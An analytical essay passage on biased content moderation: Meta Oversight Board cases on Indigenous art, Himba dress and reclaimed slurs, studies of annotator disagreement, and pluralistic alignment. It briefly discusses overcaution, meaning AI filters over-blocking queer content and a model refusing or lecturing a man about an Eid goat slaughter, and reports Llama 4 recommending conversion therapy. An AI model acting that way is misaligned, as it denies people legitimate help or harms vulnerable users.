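One of Meta's classifiers flagged the post as possible hate speech, with low confidence, and another predicted that many people would see it. Because widely shared hate speech could do a lot of damage, Meta's system sent the post to a human reviewer, who removed it the day after it went up. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer upheld the removal. No user had reported the post, so it would probably have stayed up if the classifiers hadn't triggered a review, but human reviewers made the wrong decisions to remove it and to uphold the removal.

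Meta couldn't explain the reviewers' decisions, because its moderators don't record their reasons. Both reviewers worked in the Asia-Pacific region and may have known little about North American residential schools. Meta said they didn't need that knowledge, since the artist had stated the post's purpose. Meta's internal guidance may have contributed to the decisions, since moderators were supposed to lean towards removal when the writer's intention was unclear and had little help distinguishing quotation from endorsement.

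Meta restored the post after the Oversight Board selected the case, but took another month to tell the artist. The Board asked how often such mistakes happen. Meta measured the overall accuracy of its hate speech enforcement, but not its accuracy on posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, and it had done no specific research on wrongful removals of art or of Indigenous people's posts. The Board replied that overall accuracy is not enough, because a system that performs well on average could perform badly on the content where mistakes most harm people's rights. It also asked for data on the classifier's performance and cut-off, which Meta said it hadn't had time to prepare.

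The changes that followed were modest. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork*, the company promised in January 2022 to tell users when an appeal to the Board had led it to correct an error. The Board had also asked for a study of accuracy on posts covered by the exceptions, but Meta said only that it was assessing whether one was feasible. Neither its reviewers nor its automated systems recorded which posts stayed up because of an exception, so its experts would have had to find and label a sample by hand. Meta said that reviewers would get through fewer posts if they had to record this.

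### Himba women and the nudity rule

In the wampum case, Meta's reviewers misapplied a rule that already protected the artist, but the rule at issue in the Board's June 2025 decision on indigenous dress offered no such protection.

In July 2024, an Instagram user, apparently a tourist, posted a picture of two bare-chested women in the traditional dress of the Himba people of Namibia. Himba custom does not treat bare chests as sexual. A nudity classifier automatically removed the picture, and a human reviewer upheld the removal on appeal, according to the Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025).

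Meta's public rule bans visible female nipples, with exceptions for contexts such as breastfeeding, protest and medicine, but not for indigenous dress. Unpublished guidelines let Meta's policy specialists allow pictures of such nudity when it is socially accepted in the culture shown. Ordinary moderators couldn't apply this exception, and Meta hadn't told them to send the specialists posts that might qualify.

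The classifier therefore did what the public rule required. An auditor who used that rule as the reference label would count the removal as correct and find no excess of false positives for the Himba, even if Instagram removed every such picture. To detect this kind of suppression, the auditor would need to judge whether the picture was harmless.

The Board decided the case together with three others:

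| Post | Account | What Meta did | Board's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of two Himba women | Private user | Classifier removed it; reviewer confirmed | Restore |
| Video of Himba people dancing | Private user | Classifier flagged it twice; reviewer removed it, another confirmed | Restore |
| Yanomami women, in a post on illegal mining | Brazilian political party | Reviewer removed it; specialists restored it as newsworthy | Keep up |
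| Karo woman from Ethiopia, illustrating an article on Mayan parenting | German newspaper | Two reviewers found a violation; Meta left it up after extra review | Remove |

Both posts that Meta allowed came from accounts in cross-check, a program that gives some accounts extra review. The political party had also complained through a personal contact at Meta. A Himba woman posting her own picture would probably have had neither advantage. Meta acknowledged to the Board that deciding exceptions this way can lead to unequal enforcement.

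Meta defended the Himba removals by arguing that other people might sexualize the images and that nothing showed the women had agreed to have them shared. This is a serious argument because the women bear most of the risk when a tourist publishes their picture. The Oversight Board accepted that posing for a photograph doesn't always mean agreeing to its publication, but it inferred consent from Himba custom, from the women's looking straight at the camera and from other photos of them with the tourist. The dancers in the video appeared to be giving a public performance. These signs are better evidence that people knew about the camera than that they expected to appear on Instagram, and none of the evidence the Board describes came from the women themselves. A majority of the Board thought the newspaper's post misrepresented a Karo woman's culture by using her to illustrate an article about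 Mayans, while a minority called this a minor mistake made in good faith.

Meta's *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) records a promise to carry out the rulings within seven days. The Board had also recommended adding the unpublished exception to the public rule, which Meta listed as "assessing feasibility" as of August 2025. Publication alone might not change much, because the Board recommended that only specialists apply the exception. The classifier would keep removing pictures like the tourist's until someone sent them to those specialists. A more practical suggestion was that ordinary moderators learn to pass such posts on, using clues like hashtags, location tags, body paint and jewelry.

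The Board had already criticized Meta's nudity rules in January 2023, when it overturned the removal of two Instagram pictures of a bare-chested trans and non-binary couple whose nipples were covered. It found that the rules were unclear and disproportionately affected women and LGBTQI+ people, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Gender identity and nudity* (2024).

In these decisions, the Board uses "disproportionate" in the human rights law sense, meaning that a restriction burdens people more than its purpose justifies. The Board can reach that conclusion about the Himba posts by reading the rule and looking at the pictures, without comparing removal rates between groups. Its finding is relevant to whether Meta wrongs the Himba, but it doesn't measure how much more often Meta removes their pictures than other people's.

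### Arabic words that a queer account reclaimed

In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic words that people use to insult men they see as effeminate. In the caption, in Arabic and English, the writer said they had been abused with one of the words and wanted to reclaim the words' power. Meta's rule allowed people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way.

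According to the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), five moderators then reviewed the post. Within three hours, one user had reported it for nudity and another for sexual solicitation. The moderator who handled the first report left the post up, but the one who handled the second removed it as hate speech. The writer appealed, and a third moderator restored it. Another user then reported it as hate speech, a fourth moderator removed it, and a fifth rejected the writer's second appeal. Instagram later restored it only because a Meta employee happened to notice it and asked for a special review.

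The Board does not mention a classifier in its description of the case. Users' reports started the process, and the writer said that homophobic trolls mass-reported the account's posts. Repeated reports can lead to a wrongful removal even when moderators are fairly accurate. If five reports each go to a different moderator, and each moderator independently has a 10% chance of wrongly removing the post, there is a 41% chance that at least one will remove it.

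All five moderators were fluent in Arabic, so a language barrier doesn't explain the error, though fluent speakers may not know how queer people use these words. The Board thought Meta's guidance might be insufficient, noted that moderators received it only in English, and recommended translating it. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, the company refused because all its moderators read English and translations would lag behind frequent updates.

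Meta says its regional teams study how people use a word locally and collect at least 50 posts containing it before Meta adds it to a slur list, and that they review the lists every year. If a moderator lacks the context to tell whether a use is permitted, Meta leans towards treating the post as a violation. That default favors people who state their intent, which friends who call each other by a reclaimed slur rarely do.

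Instagram also removed an English-language Pride post, according to another Oversight Board case from 2022. The post quoted James Baldwin and included a photo of a man holding a sign that turned an anti-gay slur into a title of respect. Instagram restored it after the Board raised the appeal. In its decision on the Arabic words, the Board repeated its view that checking hate speech enforcement as a whole is not enough and that Meta must consider effects on particular marginalized groups. Meta's accuracy checks still did not separate out reclaimed words.

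### "Shaheed", and Arabic compared with Hebrew

"Shaheed" is an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", although speakers also use it for victims of crime or accidents. Meta used to treat the word as praise and remove any post that applied it to someone on its list of dangerous individuals. In a 2024 policy opinion, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*, the Oversight Board called this blanket ban overbroad. It recommended removing such posts only when they broke another rule or contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. Meta adopted that approach later in the year.

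Meta had told the Board that "shaheed" accounted for more removals than any other single word or phrase on its platforms. That count includes both rightful and wrongful removals. It shows how much speech depended on one contested translation, but not how many of the removed posts were harmless. A common word will lead to many removals even if moderators rarely misjudge it.

Meta hired the consultancy BSR to examine its conduct during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. In *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022), BSR, which had access to internal data, concluded that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content and missed more harmful content in Hebrew. One cause was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it searched Arabic posts far more actively.

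BSR also traced mistakes to people. Meta sent some posts in Palestinian Arabic to moderators who didn't know the dialect. A contractor added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a blocklist after consulting a US government sanctions list that includes the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group. This hid the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from search results. BSR found no evidence of deliberate bias but said the effects were biased.

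This is much stronger evidence of unequal treatment than any single appeal, because it includes a comparison group and covers both kinds of error. But wrongful removals per user depend on how much people post as well as on the false positive rate. If Arabic speakers posted more about the fighting than Hebrew speakers did, they would have had more wrongful removals per user even if every harmless post faced the same risk of removal. BSR's public report gives the direction of the differences but not the underlying rates, and it covers one crisis under systems that Meta has since changed.

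### What LGBTQ advocates measured

Advocacy reports often mix experiments, surveys and personal experience, which makes their claims sound equally well supported. On October 31, 2026, the British news outlet QueerAF claimed in *AI systems are censoring queer content and reducing LGBTQIA+ visibility* that AI systems have started blocking the word "queer" because of its history as a slur, but gave no figure for how often this happens.

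Some of the research it cites addresses other questions. It links to a 2023 paper by Queer in AI to support the argument that AI's narrow categories don't suit queer identities, but the paper is a case study of how that volunteer organization works. It also cites Pierson and Tait, who warn against using language models for research in queer archives because a model treats a gap in the records as missing data, while a historian may recognize it as a sign that someone hid or destroyed records. Their argument is about how models interpret history and doesn't depend on whether filters block queer posts.

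QueerAF reports asking Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT 168 questions about trans people, based partly on a survey of its readers (Parsons, 2026, in *Revealed*). Of the 504 answers, 94% contained at least one legal or medical term. Chloe Turner, the researcher who worked on the test, argues that the answers present trans life as something for doctors and courts to decide, and neglect what trans people know about themselves.

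The 94% figure only weakly supports that argument. The questions covered healthcare and policy as well as history and personal experience, and a good answer about healthcare has to use medical terms. A single mention of Britain's National Health Service seems to be enough to count. Parsons makes a more interesting claim, that the pattern also appeared when the question was about something else, but the overall figure doesn't separate those answers. The test also didn't include similar questions about other groups, such as pregnant women or disabled people, for comparison. At most, it measures framing, which is closer to omission than to refusal.

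*Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter* reached a more mixed conclusion. Its researchers put real questions about trans identity from Quora to two popular models and used their own knowledge of trans communities to interpret the answers. The models gave pro-trans answers even to very hostile questions, but some answers were highly transphobic. An answer can be supportive and still rely too much on medical language, so the two results are compatible.

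*Build for Everyone* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group GLAAD, has a chapter on content moderation, and Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) lists the suppression of legitimate speech among the problems the report raises. Ellerton's *GLAAD Warns AI Could Amplify LGBTQ Bias* (2026) reports GLAAD's warning that systems that don't understand context tend to over-block queer content, but gives no rate. It also cites a survey by LGBT Tech in which 73% of queer adults and 89% of trans people said they feared misinformation spread by AI, which measures worry rather than how often content is blocked. Its most concrete example is Meta's Llama 4 reportedly recommending conversion therapy to the parent of a child who had just come out. That is a failure to protect queer people, and a more cautious model might have avoided it.

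Measured support for the claim about over-blocking comes mainly from experiments and studies of existing posts. In their experiments, Hartmann and colleagues found that LGBTQ words raised hate scores on every commercial service they tested, while Dias Oliva and colleagues studied drag queens' tweets. Testimony can point to causes of wrongful removals that tests of classifiers would miss, such as the mass reporting that the Arabic account complained about.

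### What appeals cannot show

A removed post reaches Meta's Oversight Board only if Meta refers the case, or if the post's owner notices the removal, appeals to Meta, loses, appeals to the Board and is chosen. The Board chose the Arabic case because it considers over-moderation of persecuted minorities a serious threat. That is a sensible way to choose cases, but it means we can't estimate how common minority cases are from the number on the Board's list.

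Appeal records also don't show how many harmless posts each group made or how many of those were removed. In an invented example, Meta wrongly removes 100 of 2,000 harmless posts about indigenous ceremonies (5%) and 1,000 of 100,000 harmless posts about weddings (1%). If 5% of the ceremony removals and 20% of the wedding removals are successfully appealed, the records will contain 5 ceremony posts and 200 wedding posts. Someone counting successful appeals would conclude that the problem was worse for wedding posts, although ceremony posts were five times as likely to be removed. An advocacy group that helped people appeal the ceremony removals could distort the count in the other direction.

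Reviewers mistook the wampum belt's title, a quotation, for an endorsement, and the Oversight Board compares the case to an earlier one about a quotation from a Nazi official. Meta's moderators may be bad at recognizing quotations in general. Finding out whether Indigenous artists fare worse would require comparing their posts with similar ones by other artists, and there is no such comparison here.

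The cases also provide little information about the AI. A classifier clearly acted alone in only one of the removals described above, that of the picture of the two Himba women. The wampum decision describes what two classifiers did but gives no scores, cut-offs or error rates. When reviewers don't record their reasons, nobody can tell whether a classifier's flag influenced them.

Complaints about missed hate have the same weakness. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, cites an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with a juice box emoji standing for "Jews". The video shows that moderation can miss coded hate, but a single example can't be used to estimate how much it misses.

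Appeals are still good evidence that a particular failure can happen, and sometimes of how it happened. They can also reveal facts that no outside test would, such as Meta's unpublished exception for indigenous dress.

### The inquiry into language models as moderators

These cases all predate a large change in how Meta moderates. In March 2026, the company announced plans to use more advanced AI models, which it said would work in 98% of the languages people use online. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the four co-chairs of the Oversight Board (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little online text. They also warned that such models still struggle with sarcasm, humor and coded language, and asked Meta to publish its test results so that people could see how the models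 perform across cultures and conflict zones.

On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into the use of large language models in content moderation. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) states that Board members have had early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The Board invited public comments on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a post to a person, how they handle smaller languages, and how to audit them. It plans to publish guidance for the whole industry and announced no findings when it opened the inquiry. If the evidence from Meta's system stays confidential, outsiders will be unable to verify much of that guidance.

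Meta said in 2022 that recording why a post was allowed would take up its reviewers' time. Language models could remove this obstacle by attaching a label such as "quoted to condemn" to every decision, with little extra computation. The labels would make it much easier to assemble a sample of posts covered by an exception. They would be less reliable as explanations, since the reasons models give can be wrong, as Dai and colleagues found with refusals, so people would still need to check them.

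### What platforms would have to publish

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, broken down by the EU's official languages. That breakdown omits Arabic, and a figure for English combines every dialect and subject. To show whether wrongful removals fall more heavily on a minority, a platform would have to publish, at least:

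- false positive and miss rates for each group or subject, with the number of posts behind each rate, based on random samples of posts that it removed and posts that it left up
- the step that led to each removal in the sample (a classifier acting alone, a classifier's flag followed by human review, or a user's report), with the classifier's version, score and cut-off
- how often it applied each exception, in which languages, and how often the account was in a program like cross-check
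- the number of removals, appeals and restorations for each subject, so that readers can see who appeals as well as who wins

The first item is the most important and the hardest. A platform shouldn't guess which of its users are gay or Indigenous in order to audit itself, because a leak could endanger them. It can usually sample by subject or vocabulary instead, such as posts tagged "Himba" or containing a word from a slur list. Users could also volunteer details about themselves in a confidential survey. People who know the practice should then judge the posts without being told which ones the platform removed.

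An audit could start with Meta's slur lists, because the company's regional teams already collect posts for every word. But fifty posts per word are too few. If half of them were harmless, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 37% to 63%. With a few hundred posts per word, Meta could publish a useful estimate of how often people use each slur harmlessly and how often it removes those uses. It would need to draw the sample promptly. In the wampum case, Meta told the Oversight Board that it keeps its classifiers' predictions for at least 90 days, so an auditor working a year later may find the post and the decision but not the prediction.

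## What members of the communities judge acceptable

To publish a false positive rate for posts about Himba dress or reclaimed slurs, Meta would first need someone to decide which posts were harmless. People who know these practices are the obvious choice, but they often disagree, so the rate depends on whose answers the auditor uses.

Most datasets omit this disagreement because researchers typically pay a few online workers to label each text and keep only the majority's answer. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, argues that this practice treats sincere differences as errors. It also describes workers who give the answer they think the client wants because dissent can cost them money, so even a unanimous label may not reflect the workers' own views.

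Labellers also disagree about safety data for chat models. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), several language models labelled examples from the safety dataset BeaverTails, and any two of them disagreed on 10% to 20% of the examples. People would probably disagree more, according to the paper.

### Three slurs and 300 posts

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, measured disagreement within communities. They chose 100 posts for each of three slurs: an anti-gay slur (the f-word), "bitch" (the b-word) and an anti-Black slur (the n-word). Six people labelled the f-word posts, nine the b-word posts and six the n-word posts. Each annotator belonged to a community that has reclaimed the word. They answered these questions about each post:

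- If the writer belongs to the group, does the slur express pride, camaraderie among members, or neither?
- Is the use derogatory, making no assumption about the writer?
- Whom is the slur aimed at?
- What is the main context, such as a quotation, sarcasm or a discussion of the word itself? (A second context was optional.)
- Would you want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech if the writer belonged to the group? What if the writer didn't?

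The table shows the results for the last two questions. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The last two rows compare Perspective's score for attacks on identity with the share of annotators who would report each post.

| | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in favor of reporting, writer a member | 29% | 41% | 24% |
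| Answers in favor of reporting, writer an outsider | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| Agreement, writer a member | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Agreement, writer an outsider | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Average gap from Perspective, writer a member | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Average gap from Perspective, writer an outsider | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Annotators were much more willing to report outsiders, but still chose not to almost half the time. By contrast, Dorn and colleagues' gender-queer annotators judged 82.4% of posts by outsiders harmful, but they saw different posts and were asked about harm rather than reporting. Someone can find a post harmful and still not want software to report it, so an auditor who asks about harm will usually find fewer false positives than one who asks about reporting.

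Agreement among annotators was low on every question, never above 0.33. On outsiders' use of the n-word, they disagreed slightly more than chance would predict. This could happen if some wanted nearly every such post reported and others wanted almost none reported.

Some of the disagreement came from missing context. Annotators saw only the text, without the writer's profile or the rest of the conversation. One person read a tweet about wanting a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another read it as nonsense. Some of the f-word posts were about cigarettes, and at least one b-word post was about a dog. The annotators also had no training, and some found it hard to tell pride from camaraderie. Better instructions and more context would probably raise agreement.

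However, interviews with seven of the annotators showed differences that context wouldn't remove. One trans participant didn't reclaim the f-word because they felt it belonged more to cisgender gay men. Others said older people mostly use the b-word as an insult, while younger people are more likely to reclaim it.

The annotators came from three organizations for people in AI (Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML), and Chance and colleagues don't claim that the annotators represent their communities. Since people with similar professional backgrounds disagreed this much, a broader sample might well disagree more. The researchers picked posts that Detoxify had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use of the words.

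Across all three words, Perspective's scores were closer to the annotators' views of outsiders (an average gap of 0.22) than to their views of members (0.30). Chance and colleagues conclude that Perspective tends to treat writers as outsiders. But the overall difference comes entirely from the n-word. The two gaps were almost equal for the f-word, and for the b-word Perspective was closer to the annotators' views of members.

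There is good evidence that Perspective over-flags posts containing the n-word. It never scored one below 0.40, while on average only 24% of annotators would have reported the post if its writer was Black. The close match between Perspective's scores and annotators' judgments of outsiders' posts is weaker evidence, because annotators were probably split on most of those posts, and a filter that gave every post a mid-range score would also have matched them well.

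### Beliefs and group membership

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured annotators' beliefs as well as their identities. In the first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in African American English and five with swearing. They then answered questions about race, free speech, tradition and other subjects.

Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57). They rated the dialect posts as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation), but not as significantly more offensive.

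In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post received six ratings. Conservatives rated the dialect posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The link between raters' racist beliefs and their offensiveness ratings fell just short of significance, and the link with their racism ratings was not significant. The evidence that annotators miss racism is much stronger than the evidence that they over-flag the dialect, though researchers often cite this work to show that the same annotators do both.

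Black and white participants in the first study did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts. Only 13% of participants were Black and there were only five such posts, so the study could have missed a small difference. Still, hiring more Black annotators would probably not have changed these labels much. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, annotators labeled tweets differently when they were told the tweets' likely dialect.

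Group membership made more difference in *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), in which 828 Americans labelled 6,822 mostly machine-written posts about eight groups. Three members of the group and three outsiders labelled each post, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of them. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ people, Jews and Black people. With posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. Relying on members' labels would therefore mean fewer flags on posts about some groups and more on posts about others.

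Suvarna and colleagues then trained the same model on different labels and tested it against members' labels. It was 75.2% accurate when trained on members' labels, 74.9% when trained on a majority vote of members and outsiders, and 72.3% when trained on outsiders' labels. The test set had 669 posts, so the first two results differ by about two posts. The researchers recommend treating members' labels as the gold standard. Two of them, Chance and Gabriel, later co-wrote the study of the three slurs, which argues that membership alone isn't enough to produce reliable labels.

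### Asking people for their reasons

Das, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Mod-Guide*, collected people's reasons for objecting to speech, which a yes-or-no label doesn't record. Over four weeks, in private Facebook and WhatsApp groups, 22 people in Bangladesh (11 Hindus and 11 members of the Chakma, an indigenous people) contributed 132 examples of speech they found insensitive and explained the problem with each. The researchers had GPT-4 search this collection before giving feedback on a post, and prompted it to act in different roles, such as a teacher, a mediator or a judge.

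Many indigenous people live in the Chittagong Hill Tracts. One post told people who wanted the army to leave the area that they didn't even know how little they knew. GPT-4 on its own identified nothing insensitive in the post. With access to the collection, it described the post as dismissive, and a reviewer from the indigenous community considered this second response more accurate.

But the test posts came from the collection itself, so GPT-4 could look up a community member's explanation of the same post it was judging. The results don't show how well the system would handle new posts. The collection also contained no harmless posts, so the test could not measure a false positive rate. Two reviewers, one from each community, checked responses to ten posts. In one case, GPT-4 missed sexual abuse aimed at indigenous women, whether or not it had access to the collection.

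Fifteen people from majority and minority groups chose which role gave the most useful feedback. Three of them had helped with earlier parts of the study. Preferences differed by ethnicity but not detectably by religion, though a sample of 15 could easily miss a difference.

Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, asked for criticism of whole systems instead of single posts. At a 90-minute workshop during an AI conference, 16 queer people with technical or policy backgrounds split into four groups. Each group examined one hypothetical case: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a chatbot funded by personalized ads, a filter for sexually explicit images, or the work of labelling abuse to train filters. They spent half an hour looking for four kinds of harm:

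- *content*: what the system produces, promotes or removes
- *conduct*: the behavior it encourages
- *contact*: the connections between people that it creates or breaks
- *contract*: the terms that users or workers have to accept

The group studying the image filter decided that the most important choice was how to define "sexually explicit" before training begins. They added that creators who can't see the definition learn to censor themselves. The group studying labelling objected to having only two labels, "harmful" and "not harmful". They worried that annotators unfamiliar with queer culture would label drag performances harmful, and wanted labels that record several aspects of a text.

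The workshop can't show how often any of this happens. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the shared worksheets may have steered the groups towards similar conclusions. They also didn't run an ordinary audit for comparison, so they can't show that the workshop found problems experts would have missed. But the point about definitions is well supported elsewhere. Instagram's classifier was following Meta's public rule when it removed the picture of the Himba women, so the harm came from the rule.

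Annotators can also discuss their disagreements. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), this helped researchers see how people labelling hate speech interpreted the labels differently. A discussion would quickly clear up a misunderstanding about cigarettes. It could also pressure the youngest person in the room to agree with everyone else, so researchers should record each person's answer before and after the discussion.

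### How the voting rule changes the error rate

An auditor can combine conflicting labels in several ways. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes hard labels, which give each text a single answer (usually by majority vote), from soft labels, which keep the spread of answers. The auditor can also calculate separate results for each subgroup.

In this invented example, three cisgender gay men and two trans women judge 100 posts that contain the f-word. Nobody objects to 40 of the posts, and a filter flags 4 of these. Only the trans women object to another 30, of which the filter flags 18. Everyone objects to the last 30, of which it flags 27.

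| Reference label | Harmless posts | Harmless posts flagged | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70 | 22 | 31% | 10% |
| Disagreement retained | 58 | 14.8 | 26% | 19% |
| Gay men's labels | 70 | 22 | 31% | 10% |
| Trans women's labels | 40 | 4 | 10% | 25% |

Three of the five annotators accepted each disputed post. To preserve this disagreement, the auditor counts each one as 0.6 of a harmless post and 0.4 of a harmful one. The false positive rate is then (4 + 0.6 × 18) ÷ (40 + 0.6 × 30), or 26%.

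The majority vote gives exactly the same result as the gay men's labels, because the gay men outnumber the trans women. The audit's conclusion could reverse depending on whose labels it uses. If the filter wrongly flags 15% of harmless posts in a comparison group, the rate for queer users' harmless posts is about twice as high according to the majority vote, but below 15% according to the trans women's labels.

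The voting rule also matters in real data. Chance and colleagues calculated the distance between Perspective's outputs and the annotators' combined judgements on a scale from 0 to 1. For n-word posts by members of the group, the distance was 0.74 under a majority vote and 0.27 when one objection was enough to count a post as hate speech. For the f-word it was 0.69 and 0.28, and for the b-word it barely changed. Perspective's outputs for the first two words were therefore closer to the one-objection rule than to a majority vote.

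Training a model on annotators' disagreement doesn't necessarily make it more accurate on the posts they disagree about. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained three versions of a small classifier on HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. One version learned from majority votes, one from soft labels and one from each annotator separately. The first two were about 80% accurate on posts where the annotators agreed and 58% on the rest. The third was 83% accurate on the former and 55% on the latter.

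The researchers appear to have scored all three versions against the majority's labels, so a prediction that matched a dissenting annotator's label would have counted as wrong. The third version also averaged its predictions for individual annotators, which could have hidden the minority views it had learned. But when it was wrong on disputes between "hateful" and "offensive", its average confidence was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the version trained on majority votes, so a platform could use low confidence to send disputed posts to a person.

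Muhumuza and colleagues also checked whether these disagreements came from careless reading. Annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped substantially, so most of them were probably reacting to the same words but judging them differently. With only three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, the study can't show whether culture explains the different judgments.

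An audit should publish the individual labels, with each annotator's consent and without names, so that readers can test any rule for combining them. Soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer, are a sensible default for comparing filters, and separate labels for each subgroup show who disagrees. But a platform must either keep a post or remove it, so someone still has to turn these labels into a decision.

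### Who should decide

Members of a community have a strong claim to decide what is acceptable because they often know things that outsiders don't. For example, Perspective scored one post in the slur study as a likely attack when it was a paraphrase of lyrics by the rapper Noname. Members are also harmed most by both kinds of error, since they lose their own posts when a filter is too strict and see more abuse when it is too lax. We don't know whether such errors would affect the two linguistics students who labelled sentences about transgender people and others for Stranisci and colleagues.

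A few people usually speak for the whole community. A platform might consult a religious council or a national advocacy group because these are easy to find, but their leaders may not represent women, young people or dissenters. Most of the Hindus who helped Das and colleagues came from underprivileged castes, which the researchers saw as balancing upper-caste interpretations of Hinduism, but they acknowledge that their sample may not capture differences of caste, gender and regional dialect.

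The best reply is to ask many individuals in private, including people who disagree with their leaders, and to report subgroups separately where there are enough respondents. This won't settle every dispute, and it gets more expensive as the subgroups get smaller. The auditor also has to know something about what divides the community. If an auditor had recorded only whether each annotator was queer, the split between gay men and trans women in the example above would have looked like random noise.

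Speech that a community accepts can also harm outsiders. One of the Bangladeshi posts mocked people guarding Hindu temples and offered to help if the idols needed breaking. Das and colleagues point out that the post reflects the Islamic prohibition on idol worship. Muslims are well placed to explain that prohibition, but they shouldn't be the only people to decide whether an offer to break idols threatens Hindus.

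A community should have the most authority over what its words and practices mean, and less over the harm they might cause. Muslims are the best judges of whether an answer describes the Eid sacrifice properly, but a vet may know more about how much a goat suffers, and a doctor more about whether a man with diabetes can fast safely. Meaning and risk can't always be judged separately, because whether a sentence is a threat depends on both. In those cases, the people it might threaten should also have a say.

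Some members want stricter filtering. In the slur study, 24% to 41% of answers favored reporting a post even if its writer belonged to the group. Letting users choose what they see would satisfy some of these people without removing the post for everyone else. But Chance and colleagues cite a participant in an earlier study who objected to an "n-word" switch because it would also hide Black people's reclaimed uses. Such settings also leave users to protect themselves and can't restore what pretraining filters remove. For reclaimed slurs on social media, a switch still seems better than removal, since friends who want to read each other's posts can leave it off.

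Giving a community authority over labels can also require its members to read more abuse. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that the work should at least be voluntary and properly paid, with content warnings and mental health support. Participants in the queer workshop said that annotators in countries that criminalize homosexuality may be unable to explain to an employer why the work distresses them. Community members could instead write the guidance and judge disputed posts, while other annotators label the obvious abuse.

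Even if everyone in a community agreed about a reclaimed slur, a filter often couldn't apply their judgement without information about who wrote the post. Chance and colleagues oppose having platforms predict who belongs to which group, because this would support surveillance.

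## Whether written specifications can allow for legitimate cultural difference

Instagram's classifier followed Meta's public nudity rule when it removed the picture of two Himba women, so a more accurate classifier would have removed it too. The obvious remedy is a better rule. AI companies now publish specifications of how a model should behave, and could in principle word them so that a model helps with an Eid sacrifice as readily as with a deer. But the writers might allow the wrong cultural differences, or the model might not follow what they wrote.

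### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model could respect differences in values:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a public takes seriously.)
- *Steerable pluralism*: the model takes on a particular perspective when asked to, and answers faithfully from within it.
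- *Distributional pluralism*: over many runs, the model gives each answer about as often as people in a chosen population would.

For a question x, a possible answer y and a population G, distributional pluralism requires that:

chance that the model answers y to x ≈ share of G who would answer y to x

If someone asks whether it is cruel to kill a goat without stunning it, an Overton answer is probably best, giving both the welfare case for stunning and the Muslim and Jewish case for a properly performed cut. But the man in the running example asked how to slaughter his goat, not whether he should. If the model responds with a survey of opinion, he gets the same lecture he would have got with a refusal. Steerable pluralism suits him better, because he has said that the goat is for Eid and wants an answer that takes the rite for granted.

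Distributional pluralism, in which a model expresses each view as often as the population holds it, would serve people with minority views badly. If 5% of a country's people think that slaughter without stunning is humane, the model would express that view one time in twenty. That might be useful to a pollster simulating a survey, but not to someone in the 5%. The approach would be even stranger for refusals, because if 30% of people would decline to help with a request, the model would refuse it at random 30% of the time.

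Each kind also leaves a decision to whoever writes the specification. They must decide which views are reasonable for Overton pluralism, which population to match for distributional pluralism, and which perspectives the model may adopt for steerable pluralism. Steerable pluralism also works only if the model knows the perspective well. For example, a Moroccan who asks for a Maliki ruling gains little if the model gives a Hanafi one.

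### Which accommodations are legitimate

A company can't avoid these choices by staying neutral, because whatever its chat model does by default with a question about slaughter will match some people's customs better than others'. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argued in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that a state can't be neutral either, because it has to choose an official language and public holidays. In a passage that Abiri and Towfigh quote, he writes that the state "unavoidably promotes certain cultural identities".

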